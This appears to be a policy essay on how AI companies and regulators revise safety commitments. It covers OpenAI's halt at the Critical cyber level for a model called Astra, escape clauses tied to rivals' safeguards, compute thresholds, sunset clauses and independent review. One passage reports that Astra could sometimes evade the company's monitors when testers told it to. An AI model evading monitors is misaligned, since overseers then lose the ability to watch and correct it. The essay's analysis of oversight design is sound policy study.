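OpenAI's conditions also have a gap. When its advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are adequate, it considers the "baseline risk" from rivals' models. This is part of the ordinary procedure, so OpenAI could give some weight to a competitor's carelessness without formally using the clause or announcing that it had.

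Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have announced that it lowered its safeguards because of a rival. This is some evidence that OpenAI has not used its exit clause, since it would have to announce doing so. It is only weak evidence about Google DeepMind, which has no duty to make such an announcement.

### OpenAI reaches its highest level

OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model with Critical capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 it expected to update its safety framework before any model reached that level. It had not yet done so when it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development.

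OpenAI announced stricter security rules and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them. This fits the wording of the promise, because the promised halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, and OpenAI decides what they are. But it also means the company wrote its safeguards for the most dangerous level when it already had a model that needed them.

The precautions still delayed training and used a lot of compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused some training for two weeks, was holding back its largest planned run, and was using roughly 20 per cent of the compute it monitored for the monitoring itself. The two-week pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, so the finding about Astra was not the only cause of these precautions. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules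 post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework.

The delay was short. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had restarted the large training run on 28 August and confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning.

OpenAI argued that its safeguards were now sufficient. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its hacking restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model. OpenAI also gave only selected users access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. But its *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. The framework has no figure for how reliable safeguards must be, so outsiders cannot check whether these results met the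 standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 revision, had made a similar complaint and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

The episode is partial evidence against Karnofsky's worry that the threat of a halt discourages companies from finding that a model is dangerous. OpenAI concluded that its most valuable new model was dangerous and slowed down. But it faced a delay of weeks, whereas Karnofsky thought Anthropic's higher thresholds might require a pause of years. A company that reports a danger honestly when the delay is short may still hesitate when it would be much longer.

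### Did others follow Anthropic?

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's February 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The two largest have shown little sign of doing so. Google DeepMind mostly tightened its framework in April, adding the lower thresholds and recommending better protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. OpenAI kept its promise to halt at the Critical level and delayed a model under that promise.

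We do not know what either company would have promised had Anthropic decided differently, so their behaviour does not show that its decision had no effect. Google DeepMind also had less left to withdraw. By then all three companies had clauses about competitors. Anthropic widened its own in October 2024, Google DeepMind added one in February 2025, and OpenAI added one in April 2025. They may have copied one another or reached the same conclusion separately as competition increased. Williams and Freund had also hoped that others would copy Anthropic's new risk reports, but Google DeepMind did not do so in April.

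### What the laws changed

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and to explain any material change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice also call for frameworks. These rules make it riskier for a company to revise its framework silently. But it can still loosen the framework if it publishes its reasons, which is close to what the signatories promised in Seoul.

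Anthropic and OpenAI responded by writing separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under California law and the EU code. The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own policy and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, according to OpenAI (2026). The promise to halt development at the Critical level is in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI can probably revise that promise more freely than the legal document. Google DeepMind has kept a single framework.

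The laws had one effect on content. OpenAI's legal document restores harmful manipulation, which the company had removed from its own framework in 2025, along with nuclear and radiological risks. The EU code lists these risks, so a signatory cannot simply decide that they are out of scope. The result is limited, since OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers to monitor for it after release. Still, this is a rare case in which a rule kept a company from narrowing its commitments. The rule did so by fixing the list of risks while letting the company choose the safeguards.

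### Honesty against the chain reaction

The main argument for exit clauses is that a promise nobody would keep misleads everyone who relies on it. If a company would release its model once a rival had done so, regulators and customers should know this in advance. Clear conditions in the clause also let them check whether those conditions have been met. The marginal-risk reasoning behind such clauses is often sound.

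Williams and Freund accept the argument for honesty but see a problem with escape clauses. A company that can proceed only if it adds little risk has an incentive to argue that it adds little, even when that is false. Karnofsky described the same kind of pressure on a different measurement.

The main argument against such clauses is that one company's use of its clause can trigger another's. Suppose companies A, B and C have equally capable models, and each receives 1,000 dangerous requests a year and at first blocks 99 per cent of them. C has made no promises, but A and B have each promised to keep their safeguards at that level unless a comparable model has weaker ones, in which case they may lower theirs to match.

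| Event | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks | Dangerous requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three have strong safeguards | 99% | 99% | 99% | 30 |
| C weakens its safeguards to attract customers | 99% | 99% | 90% | 120 |
| B matches C | 99% | 90% | 90% | 210 |
| A matches B and C | 90% | 90% | 90% | 300 |
| C restores its safeguards | 90% | 90% | 99% | 210 |

C's carelessness has raised the number of successes tenfold, even though A and B kept to their policies throughout. The last row is worse in a way, because C has corrected its mistake but A and B need not follow, since each can point to the other. The same could happen if C's safeguards had never been weak and B had merely believed a rumour that they were.

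The example assumes that people who are refused by one company give up. If they would all have tried C next, the later steps add much less harm, and A and B have a better reason to lower their safeguards to match C's. That reason no longer applies once C restores its safeguards, so a clause should also require companies to restore theirs.

OpenAI's conditions would prevent some of this. It must confirm the facts rather than act on a rumour, and it must remain more protective than its rival. If A and B each had to stay more protective than the other, and checked again after C restored its safeguards, they would have to keep raising their own. But OpenAI has not promised to check again, or to restore its safeguards when its rival does.

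Open-weight models make the problem harder because C could not restore safeguards in copies that people had already downloaded. If the best open models stay 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in hacking ability, one of them could match Astra between January and April 2027. Both companies could then cite that model as a reason to relax their commitments.

If every developer were bound by the same safety rule, none could excuse dropping its commitments by saying that a rival had none. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI suggested such a rule around the start of December, arguing that a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind. Every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before passing each of a series of thresholds, beginning with a test of how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet proposed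 where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

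## Which rules for revision worked

A shared rule like the one OpenAI proposed would need a procedure for changing it as models improve. The eight cases include several procedures to learn from.

| Position at the start | Rule for changing it | Time from contrary evidence to change | Direction | Likeliest driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: 10^25 FLOP marks systemic risk | Commission may amend it "when necessary" | No change two years after reasoning models appeared | None | No deadline for deciding |
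| US: report models above 10^26 FLOP | Commerce Secretary updates it regularly, with no date; president can revoke it | Four months after o1-preview, but unconnected with it | Federal duty gone, same figure in state laws | Change of government |
| US: monitor open weights and restrict them only on evidence | None; officials planned thresholds but do not appear to have published them | Six months after DeepSeek-R1 | Looser | Preference for light regulation, later commercial opposition |
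| Meta publishes its leading models, OpenAI withholds its own | Executives' judgement | OpenAI: 11 days to admit a mistake, six months to publish. Meta: nine months before it published its evidence | Both publish weaker models and withhold the strongest | Competition |
| Advocates: license models from about 10^23 FLOP | None; each group decides | Up to two years | Looser | Political realism, some evidence |
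| Campaigners: pause for six months | None; each signatory or group decides | Campaigners: unclear. Amodei, an opponent: two months after the Hugging Face break-in | Campaigners stricter, Amodei closer to them | Coalition building; for Amodei, evidence |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards lag | Board may amend after consulting trustees, with a public changelog | Nine months after inconclusive tests of Claude Opus 4 | No promise to pause alone, more reporting | Expected competition |
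| OpenAI and Google DeepMind: stop if safeguards are late | Company may rewrite its policy | Neither cited contrary evidence | Google DeepMind looser; OpenAI kept its halt but added a clause about rivals | Competition |

The longest delay occurred under the most detailed procedure, the Commission's five-step process for changing its threshold, which it has not used. Altman had no procedure to follow and disowned OpenAI's policy within days. But quick changes are not necessarily prompted by evidence. The clearest example of a quick change that was is Amodei's.

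The eight cases differ in too many ways to show by themselves which procedure works best. Regulators of air pollution, aircraft and medicines have decades of experience with several of the same procedures, which helps in comparing them.

### Being able to change, having to look, having to explain

The power to revise a rule does not always come with a duty to examine the evidence for it, and neither one necessarily requires a body to explain its decisions. The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure without having to examine it. California's Department of Technology must examine the state's definitions every year but has no power to change them. SB 53 requires large developers to explain changes to their safety frameworks but does not limit the reasons they can give.

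A duty to explain changes also lets regulators leave a rule unchanged without saying why. American administrative law partly addresses this. Under a 1946 statute, according to *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010), people affected by a federal rule can ask the agency to amend it, and the agency must give reasons if it declines to consider the request. A similar right in the AI Act would have entitled France and Germany to a reasoned answer when they asked for a higher threshold.

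### A power to amend with no duty to use it

Legislators often authorize someone to change a rule and let them decide when. The AI Act does this for the compute threshold, and Biden's order did nearly the same. Neither led to a new threshold for general-purpose models. In April 2026 Bertuzzi called the European threshold an early test of how well adaptable rules fit with legal predictability. By December the Commission had not changed the threshold, which kept the rule predictable.

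McCray and colleagues suggest several reasons why agencies rarely reopen their own rules. Firms are harder to bring into compliance when a rule might soon be softened. An agency that reverses itself may look weak, and officials said they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone re-examine old ones. Outside groups also press for revision less than one might expect. Companies may prefer a poor rule that stays the same to a better one that disrupts their plans, and public-interest groups may fear having to fight over the same rule again.

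The European case was unusual because governments and experts asked for a change. The change still stalled, so a lack of outside pressure cannot fully explain why revisions stall.

### Scheduled review

A fixed review date stops policymakers from postponing the question indefinitely. McCray and colleagues looked for American regulators who had gone further and practised what they call planned adaptation. This requires committing in advance to re-examine a policy from scratch, and systematically gathering new evidence in time to do so.

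Researchers collected 32 reported initiatives, mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation. They ruled out more than half, either because they could not confirm that agencies had carried them out or because the initiatives did not involve substantive changes to rules. Six of those ruled out were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Of the rest, some involved "changing without learning", in which agencies altered rules without gathering new evidence, and others "learning without changing". For example, the highway safety agency published studies of how its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to adjust a rule. Only five initiatives met the full definition.

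Both failures occurred in AI policy. Trump revoked the reporting order without any new finding about it. Federal testers evaluated Chinese open models, but the government had not said what result would change its policy.

The best-developed of the five successes is the review of air-quality standards. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to re-examine its health standards for six pollutants every five years. Each review has three stages:

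1. Agency scientists summarise everything known about a pollutant's effects on health.
2. A committee of outside specialists checks the summary.
3. Policy officials consider whether to recommend a new standard.

The agency often missed the five-year deadline, and several reviews began only after opponents sued and courts ordered them. But it completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. It also changed which airborne particles its standard covered, from all of them to only those smaller than 10 micrometres, and later those smaller than 2.5, as studies linked the smaller particles more closely to illness. Congress had paid for much of this research, and a ten-year programme directed it towards the coming reviews.

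An AI regulator could similarly find that it is measuring the wrong thing. If the Commission considered only whether to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, it would miss the possibility that compute used at inference now matters more. It would also need to pay for studies before the review because, as McCray and colleagues point out, nobody has much reason to fund research on a question that looks closed.

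A schedule therefore seems to help if someone can enforce it and if research arrives in time. Without enforcement, it often achieves little. Bennear and Wiener (2021), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, report that every US president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, but progress has been slow. They attribute part of this to a mismatch between the institutions that carry out reviews and the three goals of review: checking that rules are still relevant, improving them, and learning how to regulate better. For the last goal, they want regulators to compare their forecasts with what happened and use the results to improve later forecasts. The Commission could easily do this, because it predicted in 2024 that the threshold would cover a handful of companies.

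California's first annual review is still to come, and the legislature can ignore it, so it could become another case of learning without changing.

### Expiry dates

A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) shows that the technique is old. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force Congress to reconsider the need for an army and vote on it publicly. Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, because legislators can act early and revisit the subject when they know more.

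Kysar (2011) disputes this, arguing that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Two of Gersen's examples show why the question is open. Congress let a ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, ten years after passing it, despite proposals to make it permanent. In March 2006, after an intense debate, it renewed most of the expiring parts of the Patriot Act, an anti-terrorism law. The expiry date forced a decision in both cases, but it could not ensure that lawmakers based that decision on evidence.

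None of the main commitments in the eight cases was set to expire automatically. The closest is the Commission's five-year power to amend the AI Act's threshold, but that power renews by default and never obliges the Commission to act.

What happens when a threshold expires matters as much as the expiry date. If the 10^25 threshold had lapsed in August 2026, the Commission would have had to act, but missing the deadline would have left the most capable models without the extra duties. Setting a replacement figure in advance would have been safer. For example, the threshold could have risen to 10^26 on that date unless the Commission published reasons for choosing a different number. Companies would have known the likely figure years ahead, and the 2023 figure would no longer have stayed in force if the Commission did nothing.

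### Escape clauses that cost something to use

The best-known analysis of escape clauses comes from monetary policy. A government that promises low inflation may be tempted to break that promise before an election, so it appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. Such a banker can be trusted to keep the promise but will do too little in a severe recession.

Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, shows that a government can do better by keeping the right to dismiss its central banker, with some loss to itself if it does so. In ordinary times dismissal is not worth the loss, so the banker can ignore the government's wishes and the promised policy holds. In an extreme shock dismissal would be worth it, so the banker gives way just far enough to avoid being dismissed. In the model, the government therefore never incurs the loss.

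The first escape clause proposed for AI companies would have been hard to use. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces the wording, which METR suggested in 2023. A company could continue past its own limits if rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. OpenAI's later clause requires a public announcement but not that admission.

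The burden of using an escape clause may explain why no company appears to have announced using one. Anthropic rewrote its policy instead. An escape clause does little to constrain a company that can more easily change the whole commitment.

### When each kind of rule is best

An invented example shows the trade-off between credibility and flexibility. Suppose a company has promised to keep a safeguard, and on 100 occasions it would gain by dropping it. On some occasions a competitor's success tempts it to drop a safeguard that still protects the public. On others, new evidence shows that the safeguard does more harm than good, so dropping it is a correction. The gains and effects are:

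| Occasion | Company's gain from dropping the safeguard | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|
| Small temptation | 2 | −4 |
| Small correction | 2 | +4 |
| Large temptation | 12 | −20 |
| Large correction | 12 | +20 |

Under a rigid rule, the company always keeps the safeguard. With full discretion, it always drops it. With an escape clause that costs the company 5, it drops the safeguard only when it stands to gain 12. Measured against the rigid rule, the effects on the public are:

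full discretion = 4 × (small corrections − small temptations) + 20 × (large corrections − large temptations)

escape clause = 20 × (large corrections − large temptations)

The best rule depends on how often each kind of occasion arises:

| Small temptations | Small corrections | Large temptations | Large corrections | Rigid rule | Full discretion | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 | **0** | −360 | −200 |
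| 60 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 | +40 | **+200** |
| 20 | 60 | 5 | 15 | 0 | **+360** | +200 |

A rigid rule is best when most pressure to change is temptation, whether large or small, and discretion is best when most of it comes from evidence. An escape clause is best when small pressures are usually temptations and large ones are usually justified.

The escape clause suits central banking because a severe recession both creates pressure to depart from the promise and justifies doing so. For AI companies, the strongest pressure to drop a safeguard may come from a rival's new product, which is no evidence that the safeguard is useless. A fixed penalty for departing from a commitment discourages departures when the pressure is weak, but allows them when it is strong, whether or not new evidence justifies them.

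In a later work, *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, Lohmann (2003) suggests making the penalty for breaking a promise depend on the reason. The penalty comes from an audience, and some audiences can tell good reasons from bad ones. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, announced a target for the money supply every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. Its reputation did not suffer, because it explained each miss to a small group of economists, bankers and wage negotiators who understood the reasons. Voters can punish a government much more severely, but most do not follow monetary policy closely enough to recognize and excuse a justified exception.

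Researchers who read every version of an AI company's safety policy can tell whether a revision improves the test schedule or weakens a promise, but they have little power over the company. Customers and investors have more power but mostly do not read the policies.

Escape clauses also affect what other people do. Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, studied countries that fixed their exchange rates but could devalue at a political cost. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages to offset the resulting inflation. Those wages raise unemployment unless the government devalues, which increases the pressure to devalue. The result can be far worse than with an exchange rate that nobody can change, even if the government never uses the clause. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy, where unemployment was 12.0 per cent in 1989, against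 9.6 per cent in the European Community.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses about rivals could have a similar effect. If each company expects the other to lower its safeguards soon, it has less reason to invest in its own, and may then find it harder to keep its promise. There is no evidence yet that this has happened.

### Executive discretion

Governments and companies can revise a policy quickly when the decision is left to their discretion. The Commerce Department imposed and lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models within three weeks, and Meta went from closing its leading model to promising open weights again in four months. Legislatures rarely move that fast, and speed is valuable when a model has a dangerous new ability.

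The same freedom lets decision-makers ignore evidence or keep their reasons private, as the department did. OpenAI published its tests of gpt-oss, but no rule required it to.

Companies may also change their behaviour to influence a regulator who is free to revise policy. *Environmental Regulation with Innovation and Learning* models a polluting firm that chooses its technology before the regulator knows how much damage the pollution does. When there is little uncertainty, a fixed rule works better, because a regulator who can change policy gives the firm a reason to distort its investment. The large uncertainty about AI strengthens the case for letting regulators revise policy. But investment can still limit a regulator's choices. Start-ups' reliance on open models helped to do this in July 2026, whether or not anyone had planned it.

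### Company policies with public version histories

Because Anthropic controls its own policy, it could correct its testing schedule after a year, much faster than most regulators could have. Its public changelog also let outsiders see that the company had narrowed a security standard shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4.

Karnofsky wants readers to judge each revision on its merits. He writes that it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons" but not hard to change every policy. A changelog helps people notice bad reasons, but it makes acting on those reasons harder only if someone objects and the company cares. He had counted on companies wanting to avoid embarrassment, which is close to the audience penalty Lohmann describes. That penalty varies between companies. Google DeepMind dropped a similar promise and drew far less criticism.

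A version history also allows a rough test of whether revisions reflect learning. If new evidence is as likely to call for stricter rules as for looser ones, revisions should go in both directions, as they did for air quality. Many of Anthropic's revisions fit that pattern. But three of the changes most closely related to its promise to pause all loosened it: the wider escape clause of 2024, the narrower security standard of 2025, and the removal of the promise in 2026. If loosening and tightening were equally likely each time, all three changes would go the same way a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that something other than learning influenced them.

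### Outside review

All five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide whether to change the rule. Aviation is the clearest example. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. The board was once in the same government department as the FAA. In 1974 cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners, and critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations about the doors. Congress made the board independent the following year.

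FAA staff may still help with investigations, but they take no part in deciding the probable cause of an accident. The board has issued well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80 per cent of them.

METR's reviews of Anthropic share some of these features, but Anthropic decided what METR could publish and can end its access. Under an arrangement closer to the safety board's, company staff would assist the reviewers but not control the findings. The European threshold has no equivalent. The AI Act's scientific panel can warn the Commission about a particular model, but nobody is responsible for reporting regularly on the threshold itself.

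Independent reviewers could also help an escape clause distinguish corrections from temptations. In the invented example, suppose they examine each occasion before the company acts. Dropping the safeguard costs the company 1 if they call the occasion a correction and 15 if they call it a temptation. With these costs, the company always follows their judgement. If the reviewers are right four times in five, the public benefits are 36, 236 and 396 in the three rows of the table, higher than under the other rules in every row. If they are right only seven times in ten, the result in the first row is −36, and a rigid rule would be better there. Where temptation is common, review is therefore worth having only if it is fairly accurate, and reviewers who see only redacted evidence will be wrong more often.

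Agencies seldom set up such arrangements for themselves. McCray and colleagues found that outside bodies, often Congress, imposed planned adaptation on executive agencies. AI companies have invited outside reviewers, but they have less reason to accept reviewers they cannot remove.

### How much evidence to wait for

These designs help only after someone has made a commitment. Researchers also disagree about how much evidence should be needed to make one. On 24 September 2024, five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence. They feared that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good, and saw "no solid evidence" behind the American and European compute thresholds.

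They proposed more research on marginal risk, more transparency and an early-warning system. They also wanted a blueprint that would match possible conditions, such as a model gaining a certain ability, with policy responses. The newsletter Transformer noted that this closely resembles an if-then commitment.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that waiting can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and an unprecedented danger leaves no record until it happens. They note that the Challenger space shuttle flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. They also describe how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation.

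Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between what they call substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but think it is a reason to require labels sooner. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of these and the United States one.

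They defend compute thresholds on the same grounds. They argue that if a threshold only triggers registration, the worst outcome is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork, a burden they call practically negligible. The European experience suggests this is too optimistic, because someone must read the paperwork and the Commission's evaluation unit is small. But a staff shortage does not justify having no reports.

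The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted developers to disclose more and thought a registry might help. Casper and colleagues object that the proposed milestones are too vague for anyone to know when policymakers have reached them, so opponents of regulation could keep asking for more evidence indefinitely. They also note that five of the article's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. Readers should have known this, though it does not show that the argument is wrong.

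Several of the same researchers later helped write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto. The report counts modelling and prediction as evidence alongside harm that has already occurred, which leaves more room to act before a disaster than requiring observed harm would. It also warns that early design choices can shape policy long afterwards.

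The 2024 article implies that a government should write down its conditions and responses in advance, as NTIA planned to do for open weights, and require strong evidence before it restricts models. Casper and colleagues' argument implies that reporting requirements should come first, even if they are based on a rough measure such as compute. A government could do both, using the reports to check whether the conditions for a restriction have been met.

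Both sides say much less about the evidence needed to remove a rule than about the evidence needed to adopt one. Biden's reporting duty would have supplied some of the information that both sides wanted, yet Trump could revoke the duty without explaining why. If the government had first been required to publish what it would no longer learn and how it would replace that information, Trump could still have revoked the duty, but the loss would have been visible before he decided.
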